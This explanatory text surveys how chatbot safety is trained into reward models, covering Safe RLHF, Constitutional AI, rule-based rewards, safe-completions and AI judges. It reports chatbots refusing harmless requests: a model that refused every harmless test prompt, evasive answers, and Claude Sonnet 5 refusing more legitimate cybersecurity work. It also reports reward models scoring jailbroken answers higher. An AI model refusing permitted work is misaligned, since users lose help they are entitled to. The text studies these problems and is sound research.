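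The Borda count also doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover an answer's average utility from comparisons alone. Average utility here means how good the answer is, averaged over everyone's strength of feeling. Developers who want severity to matter have to collect data on it separately.

To test how hidden context affects reward models in practice, they trained several on HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreak prompts, each paired with one safe answer and one that complied with the jailbreak. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts on which the model scored the unsafe answer higher. They also measured how often each model scored the human-preferred answer higher on ordinary helpfulness pairs.

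| Training data and method | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, predicting a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, using the low end of that range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that combining helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model is one cause of jailbreaks. The results support a narrower claim. Adding the harmlessness data halved the jailbreak rate compared with helpfulness data alone, and the model with the lowest rate judged helpfulness no better than chance. The experiment also tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how often a tuned chatbot would comply with jailbreak prompts.

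The last two rows come from their remedy, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. An answer that some raters would love and others would hate gets a wide distribution. Tuning can then use a pessimistic score, such as the distribution's 1st percentile. For example, if scores follow a bell curve, a jailbroken answer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a pessimistic score of −1.33. A refusal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 gets −0.93, so it ranks higher.

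This remedy works even when nobody recorded which goal a rater had in mind. But it penalises disagreement of any kind, so it could also mark down a frank answer on a contested political question.

Pooling also had drawbacks in more recent experiments. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, or both. Models trained on both often did worse than the better of the two models trained on a single half. Even when they ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero.

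Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, the share of test items that at least one specialist got right and the mixed model also got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. These figures probably exaggerate the loss from mixing. The harmlessness specialist preferred refusing on nearly 99% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but also on about 94% of the safe ones. Together, a model that always favours refusing and one that never does would get every item right, and no mixed model could be expected to match that.

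The same caution applies to tests in which the worse answer looks helpful. On one such test, the harmlessness specialist scored 74%, the helpfulness specialist 23% and the mixed model 21%. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive answers. But the training may just have taught the model to rate eager answers lower, since the same specialist scored only 16–38% on standard tests of helpfulness.

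Their analysis of the models' internals is better evidence of a real conflict. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other. When the researchers copied these shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model, its scores moved in opposite directions for the two specialists. They used only small models, and the conflict may be weaker in larger ones.

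### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta was already using separate reward models in 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the chat models of that name, the company trained one model for helpfulness and one for safety, then combined them with a switch:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

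Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Meta rescaled the result before tuning. The tag covers prompts that are likely to provoke unsafe answers, and the threshold of 0.15 is meant to catch unsafe answers to other prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore often receive its full helpfulness score.

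The switch also makes the reward jump at the safety threshold. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.90 if its safety score is 0.16. Tuning could therefore lead to answers that are just safe enough to pass. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, which could encourage bare refusals. Meta may have reduced that risk by including 10% helpfulness comparisons in the safety model's training data, which particularly improved the model's accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe.

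Each reward model beat the other on its own kind of data, but the helpfulness model had the larger lead. On helpfulness pairs, it was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety pairs, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The helpfulness model may have done so well on safety pairs because it had also seen safety data in training. Meta thought separate models made the task easier, but these figures don't include a single model trained for both goals, so we can't tell from them how much separation helped.

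### Safe RLHF: maximising reward under a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the switch with a constraint, training the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. Raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, and the harm judgements train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

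A limit on harm needs a fixed point of reference, and ordinary Bradley-Terry scores have none. Dai and colleagues supply one by adding the safe and unsafe marks to the loss:

−ln sigmoid(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − ln sigmoid(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − ln sigmoid(s₂ × C(less harmful)).

C is the cost, and each s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model which answer is worse. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it, as if each answer were also compared with an imaginary one whose cost is zero. If both answers in a pair are unsafe, the model can learn that one is worse and still give both a positive cost.

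Ideally every answer would have a cost below zero. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0.

A larger d makes the limit stricter. To solve the problem, they turn it into a contest over a single expression, known as the Lagrangian:

−(average reward) + λ × (average cost + d).

Training adjusts the policy to make this expression small and the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, to make it large. In effect, λ is the price of harm. After each step it changes according to

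ln λ(next) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d),

where α sets the speed. In the second of their three rounds of training, λ started at 0.5, α was 0.04 and the average cost had to stay at or below −3. If the average were −1, λ would rise to 0.52 on the next step, and training would put more weight on reducing harm. If the average then dropped to −4, λ would fall back to 0.51. They also divide the update by 1 + λ, so the cost has a third of the total weight when λ is 0.5 and two thirds when it is 2.

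Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model with no particular safety training. After three rounds, raters marked 2.45% of its answers to the researchers' own test prompts as harmful, down from 53.08%. Human judges also rated it 364 Elo points above the original model on helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and 238 points above it on harmlessness, a win rate of about 80%.

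These gains can't all be attributed to separation. Each round also brought new labels, and from the second round on, the researchers attacked the latest chatbot themselves and added prompts that had exposed its weaknesses. They don't report a separate rate of over-refusal, so some of the drop in harmful answers could come from needless refusals.

To test the moving multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained chatbots on reward − ν × cost, with ν fixed at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one goal at the expense of the other. The moderate values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's judgements. Replacing the cost model with a plain safety classifier also worked much less well, which suggests the rankings contain useful information beyond the safe and unsafe marks.

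The average cost can meet the limit even when some answers are seriously harmful. If 95% of answers have a cost of −4 and the other 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, which satisfies a limit of −3. The average also depends on the training prompts, because adding thousands of cooking questions would lower it without making any dangerous answer safer.

### Whether separate labels produce better chatbots

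Raters seem to answer more consistently when asked about helpfulness and safety separately. In Dai and colleagues' project, raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers' approval rate for the labels was at least 90% with separate questions and below 80% with the single question. A chatbot tuned on the overall preference labels became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

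Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They tuned three generations of Alpaca models and measured how often each tuned model beat the model it started from. BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group, also labels the two separately.

| Starting model and measure | BeaverTails, dual labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, single label | PKU-SafeRLHF, dual labels |
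|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1, helpfulness | 76.8% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca 1, harmlessness | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2, helpfulness | 78.7% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca 2, harmlessness | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3, helpfulness | 74.9% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Alpaca 3, harmlessness | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Within PKU-SafeRLHF, dual labels outperformed single labels in every row, by an average of about 5 points on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness. But Ji and colleagues used Safe RLHF with the dual labels and ordinary RLHF with the single ones, so the labels and the training method changed together. Dai and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. Their fixed-weight chatbots also used dual labels but performed worse than Safe RLHF, so the multiplier's adjustment during training probably accounts for part of the advantage. A fairer test would combine the two dual-label scores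 with a fixed weight and compare the result with ordinary RLHF on the single label.

The BeaverTails column suggests that dual labels don't guarantee better results. Chatbots tuned on BeaverTails used both dual labels and Safe RLHF, yet they did worse in every row than chatbots tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF's single label. The quality of the prompts, answers and judgements seems to have mattered at least as much as separating harmlessness from helpfulness.

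### Later constraints and adjustable weights

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text, using the same reward, cost and multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) tries to fix the approach's weak points with a fixed penalty for breaking the safety constraint.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which is directly relevant to rare but serious harm. SafeDPO trains the chatbot by supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the chatbot generates an answer, so a developer could adjust the balance without tuning the model again.

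Other methods train one chatbot to follow different balances between harmlessness and helpfulness. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), the prompt includes a weight for each goal, such as 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness. The chatbot writes two answers, a separate reward model for each goal picks the better one by that goal, and training minimises the weighted sum of the goals' direct preference optimisation losses.

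When the two reward models disagree, this loss has the same arithmetic as a pooled dataset. If the harmlessness model scores the refusal higher and the helpfulness model scores the other answer higher, the weighted loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of refusing. With the weights reversed, the gap is −0.85. Unlike with a pooled dataset, the developer sets the ratio of the weights deliberately and can change it for each prompt.

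Xie and colleagues found that an earlier method of this kind, MO-ODPO, often produced similar answers under different weights. They added a second loss that encourages each answer to reflect the weights in its prompt, and reported that this improved control. Better control does not always make a model safer, because if users can set the weights, someone with a dangerous request can set the harmlessness weight to zero.

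### The costs of separating the goals

Asking separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness roughly doubles the number of preference labels, but may not double the cost, because raters only have to read the answers once. Training raters also takes work. Dai and colleagues kept only 70 of about 200 candidates after a test, and wrote two guides because workers could find it hard to judge the two qualities independently.

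A Chatbot Arena vote records one overall choice that can't be split afterwards into helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer who wants a harm judgement on the same pair has to collect it. The old votes can still train the helpfulness model if a cost model offsets their penalty for refusing. For example, if the reward model scores a refusal 0.94 lower than a dangerous answer, and the cost model assigns a cost of 2 to the answer and −4 to the refusal, the refusal gets the higher combined score once λ, the weight on cost, exceeds about 0.16.

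Too high a multiplier λ would cause over-refusal. Suppose the request is harmless and the cost model gives a full answer −4 and a refusal −6. Both are safe, but the refusal's lower cost still raises its combined reward, which exceeds the full answer's once λ is above 0.47. In this example, the chatbot behaves sensibly only if λ stays between the earlier threshold and 0.47. A developer should therefore check whether the cost model scores refusals of harmless requests lower than safe, useful answers.

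Someone also has to choose the limit. Dai and colleagues set it at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, while Meta chose a threshold that missed 45% of unsafe answers. Ji and colleagues found that a cost of zero matched the point where human raters began to call answers safe. This finding helps define an unsafe answer, but it doesn't determine how many unsafe answers are acceptable or how much helpfulness to give up to prevent one.

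Separating the goals doesn't help when raters disagree about harm itself. Dai and colleagues gave raters a separate question about safety and a list of harm categories, but the raters still disagreed in a third of cases about which answer was safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context rather than the answers themselves. In one version of their method, this share was 11% for HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and 23% for its harmlessness data, before the two were pooled. Some of the 23% may reflect workers who understood "harmful" differently.

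Ji and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to harmful content varies by region. If some raters consider blasphemy a serious harm and others don't consider it harmful, the cost model will learn something in between. Developers can set a single definition of harm with written rules, but they still have to decide whose definition to use.

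## Using AI judges and written rules in place of human votes

A language model can judge any number of answers against a developer's written standard for what counts as harmful, so the safety part of the reward no longer has to come from human votes. Anthropic tried this in 2022, and OpenAI has since built two versions of its own. People still have to write the standard and check the model's judgments against cases they have labelled.

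### Constitutional AI

Anthropic turned to written principles partly because its earlier chatbots had become evasive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, blame their crowdworkers' labels, which had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. The researchers wanted a chatbot that declines dangerous requests and explains why. Their method replaces all human labels for harm with short written principles, 16 for each of two training stages, while people still judge helpfulness.

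In the first stage, a chatbot tuned only for helpfulness answers a red-team prompt, usually harmfully. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and then revise it, and they repeat this until there are four revisions. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The chatbot first recommends an app, but after revision it advises against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers then fine-tune a language model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

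In the second stage, the fine-tuned chatbot writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and another language model picks one of them according to a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This stage produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a single reward model. Harmlessness made up 57% of the pairs, compared with 27% in HH-RLHF.

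The AI labels also include the judging model's confidence. If the judging model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, the reward model's target is 0.7 instead of 1, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two answers' scores. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was almost always nearly certain, and the tuned chatbots gave more extreme answers. The researchers then limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap to at most 0.41.

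Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained with the older human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favored the new method, because the people who made the older labels had judged only harm, while those who tested the finished chatbots were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a language model applies a standard better than people would with the same instructions.

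With too much training, the chatbot became harsh towards users or told red-teamers that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. To make the same change with human labels, they would have had to collect new ones.

### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judging model a lot of discretion. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to specify which requests OpenAI's chatbots should refuse and in what style.

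A small amount of human data had also caused problems for the researchers. In their first attempt, experienced annotators' safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, yet the tuned chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data came with a low-rated refusal, so examples of good refusals outnumbered examples of bad ones three to one. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers fixed the data by adding a low-rated refusal to every harmless prompt.

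Rule-based rewards start from two written policies. One sorts requests into categories, and the other assigns each category a type of response: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal for users at risk of self-harm, or compliance. The researchers break each type down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user's values". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. From these, the method also calculates how likely the answer is to belong to each of five classes, ranging from ideal to disallowed. The probabilities are the features φ in

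total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ (w × φ).

To find the weights w, the researchers have a language model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. The fit then minimises

max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer)),

where R is the total reward. The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. With only about 20 features for each type of response, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The human labels consist of 518 answers that the researchers marked themselves to refine the grader's instructions.

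Mu and colleagues also tried setting the class weights by hand, which makes a score easy to follow. An ideal answer gets 1, an acceptable answer with a flawed style gets 1/3, an undesired or illogical answer gets −1/3, and disallowed content gets −1. In a made-up example, a user asks for malware, and the grader gives a polite refusal a 90% chance of being ideal and a 10% chance of being acceptable with a flawed style. The refusal's rule score is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.93.

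| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Rule score | Total | Total with weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 0.2 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 2.07 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Working malware | 1.5 | −0.97 | 0.53 | −0.43 |

With the original weights, the malware scores higher than the scolding refusal because the helpfulness model gives it such a high score. Doubling the weights puts all three answers in the right order, with each scoring at least 1 higher than the next. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights for the same purpose, but it can change each one separately.

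Researchers who knew the policies well then compared three chatbots without knowing which was which.

| Safety training added to the helpfulness data | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels, after the fix | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score weights the two percentages equally, so a chatbot with no safety training can score higher than one that never produced disallowed content. The trade-off is clearer on public prompts. Using rules instead of human labels cut over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts from 4.5% to 0.5%. But it raised the share of disallowed answers from 0.2% to 4.0% on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A developer worried about serious violence might reasonably prefer the human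 labels.

Rules can also correct an existing reward model. When the researchers added them to the one trained on human safety labels, over-refusal fell by about 16 points. Adding them to another, trained on outdated safety labels, reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusals. The grader has to be accurate, though, and the share of propositions graded correctly ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

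### Safe-completions

OpenAI trained its later reasoning models, o1 and o3, to consult a written policy before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. Their safety training still rewarded the right choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused, in a single sentence, the one that began "Tell me how to".

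Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the model based on the content of its answers. The policy for illegal acts now prohibits answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed, usable instructions. It should still refuse if a user states an intention to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

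In the last stage of training, one model scores an answer's safety s from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness h on the same scale. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s.

An answer can be helpful by doing the task, or by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives. If a request is too dangerous to fulfil, full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.1, while a refusal that directs the user to safe help might get a reward of 0.6. A refusal therefore gets a low reward unless it helps the user in some way.

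With rule-based rewards, a large helpfulness score can outweigh a penalty for harm, as the malware example showed. Multiplying helpfulness by the safety score s prevents this when s is zero, but not when the violation is mild. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety earns 0.63, slightly more than the 0.6 for the safe alternative. The result depends on how well the safety model scores borderline answers.

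Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completions model was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal acts. A smaller share of its unsafe answers were seriously harmful.

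Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from how the scale scores refusals, because the new training teaches the model to write the kinds that score higher. A bare refusal gets 1 point, one with safety advice gets 2, and one with useful alternatives gets 3.

The human evaluation is more convincing, because OpenAI didn't show the reviewers its policy. Three to five people compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%, and also preferred it when asked to weigh helpfulness against harm. So people who hadn't made the requests themselves could favour the safer model when it was also more useful.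 But neither model was designed to comply fully, and users in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred full compliance to partial compliance.

Researchers have since looked for ways to produce similar answers while the chatbot is running. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that adjusts a model's internal activity to steer it towards safe content suited to the type of risk. *ALTSTEER* itself aims to leave unchanged which requests the model refuses, and steers those refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

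### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI's recent disclosures make it hard to tell whether human votes still shape its chatbots' safety. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the safe completion rate as its main measure for difficult safety prompts and checks for over-refusal. According to the card, the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. The model also applies stricter limits to users under 18 and can do so for users flagged as potentially high risk. According to the training section, the model learns to follow OpenAI's policies through reinforcement learning, but the section doesn't mention human preference data.

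OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate document for European regulators, lists more sources of data. They include conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and material created by OpenAI and its vendors. OpenAI may also use other models to generate examples for safety training. Any of these categories could include preference labels, but the summary doesn't mention such labels. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so these documents may not describe OpenAI's current training.

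Anthropic still relies on a constitution, though its training has changed since 2022. It says that it tuned Claude Opus 4.7 to behave in line with the values in "Claude's constitution". That statement gives the goal of the tuning, but not how much of the feedback came from people. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic still used human feedback, along with AI feedback, to train that earlier model. His report doesn't establish whether the human feedback covered harmful requests.

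A written standard hasn't ended the tension between safety and over-refusal. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did. On cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Whether AI judges are neutral

Many developers also use AI judges without a written safety standard and ask them only which of two answers is better. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested whether such judges treat refusals the way users do. He gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B the 49,938 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from his earlier study.

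| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of normal answers, without ties | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Win rate of ethical refusals, without ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Win rate of technical refusals, without ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Change in chance of winning for an ethical refusal | −32 points | −12 points | −23 points |
| Change in chance of winning for a technical refusal | −20 points | −20 points | −29 points |

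The last two rows come from a regression that accounts for the length of both answers and for whether the rival also refused. Users penalised ethical refusals 12 points more than technical ones, while GPT-4o penalised them 8 points less and Llama 6 points less. On ethical refusals, GPT-4o's penalty was 20 points smaller than the users' and Llama's was 9 points smaller. Pasch calls this leniency "moderation bias".

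Ethical refusals win 8% of users' votes and 31% of GPT-4o's verdicts when ties are included. Part of this nearly fourfold difference arises because the AI judges' verdicts included far fewer ties than users' votes did. Without ties, GPT-4o's rate is still a little under three times the users' rate.

Both judges still preferred normal answers to ethical refusals. A reward model trained on their choices would probably learn to score these refusals lower, though not by as much as one trained on users' votes. The Tulu 3 mixture, which GPT-4o labelled, fits this pattern. Developers who replace voters with an AI judge therefore still need to tell the judge which requests a chatbot should refuse.

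Pasch suspects that safety training made the judges more lenient, but he didn't observe that training. Another possible reason is that the judges hadn't made the requests, so they lost nothing when one was refused.

There is a good case for the judges' verdicts, because a judge can apply a norm that accounts for the people an answer might hurt, the company's legal duties, and the needs of children who use the chatbot. On this view, the gap between judges and users is a correction that safety training was meant to produce.

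The case against AI judges and written rules is that they apply their makers' norms and hide the downsides for users. A company can train one model to favour refusals, use it to judge the next, and then report the high score as evidence of safety. This process leaves out users who found the refusals useless. Pasch warns that a narrow idea of responsible behaviour could become self-reinforcing and hard for outsiders to see or challenge.

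Which of these is closer to the truth depends on which prompts make the judges lenient toward refusals. If they are mainly dangerous prompts, the judges are rewarding harm avoidance that the votes don't, but if the judges are just as lenient on harmless prompts, they are rewarding over-refusal. His results don't separate the two cases, though over-refusal is a concern because a moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to these ethical refusals.

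Constitutional AI also has this problem, but it makes the norm easier to examine. Bai and colleagues argue that every developer chooses principles for a chatbot, even if nobody writes them down. People outside the company can criticise a published rule and test a judge against it, which they can't easily do with GPT-4o's unstated preferences.

A judge can also misapply a clear rule. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's judgments with human labels, they matched in 95 of 100 cases on whether an answer complied. Among 77 refusals, they matched only 83% of the time on whether the answer gave real alternative help, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61. Safe-completion training rewards that kind of help, so developers who use it should have people check a sample of the judge's scores for alternative help.

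### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the audit found, and a dataset may have more than one problem.

| What the audit found | Remedy to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen and rejected columns are swapped, or raters reverse their own choices when asked again | Relabel the affected pairs | Whether the corrections removed real minority views |
| Both answers to a dangerous prompt are harmful | Add a safe answer, or remove the pair | Whether the new answer helps as well as declining |
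| Few harmless prompts include a refusal that loses | Add such pairs, or a rule that penalises needless refusals | Refusal rates on harmless prompts that look dangerous |
| Raters judge helpfulness and harm consistently, but one label mixes the two | Collect separate labels and train separate reward models | Whether the harm model favours refusals of safe requests |
| Most raters choose harmful answers to dangerous requests | Keep the votes for helpfulness and take safety from written rules | Unsafe answers that are helpful enough to outweigh the rules |
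| Raters reward bare refusals | Score the safety of the answer and the help it still gives | Whether people agree with the grader about that help |
| Few pairs differ in safety | Generate new pairs and have an AI judge label them under a written standard | A sample that people have labelled under the same standard |
| Raters disagree about what counts as harm | Decide on a policy before collecting more labels | How the policy treats the cases that divided them |

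When the mistakes are few and easy to identify, relabelling takes the least work. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 labels and showed that relabelling can also change a learned preference even when the original votes weren't mistakes. Adding a rule to the reward has a similar effect, but it leaves the data intact, and the rule is easier to change.

Separate rewards suit a developer who trusts the raters' judgement of harm but wants to control how much it counts, perhaps through a constraint like Safe RLHF's. They don't help if the raters apply the wrong standard. Rules make more sense when the developer already knows what the chatbot should do and can express it as simple questions about an answer. For requests where the danger depends on how much detail the answer gives, a graded safety score works better than a rule that only checks whether the chatbot refused.

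AI judges can supply the labels or scores for any of these methods. Before using a judge, the developer should test it separately on warranted refusals and over-refusals. The developer should also compare different judges on the same cases, since GPT-4o and Llama differed by 11 points on ethical refusals.

A developer who no longer trusts Chatbot Arena's votes on safety can still use them. Votes on harmless prompts can show where the chatbot refuses too much. For dangerous prompts, the developer can decide whether the chatbot should refuse without consulting the votes, then use them to choose the kind of refusal users dislike least.
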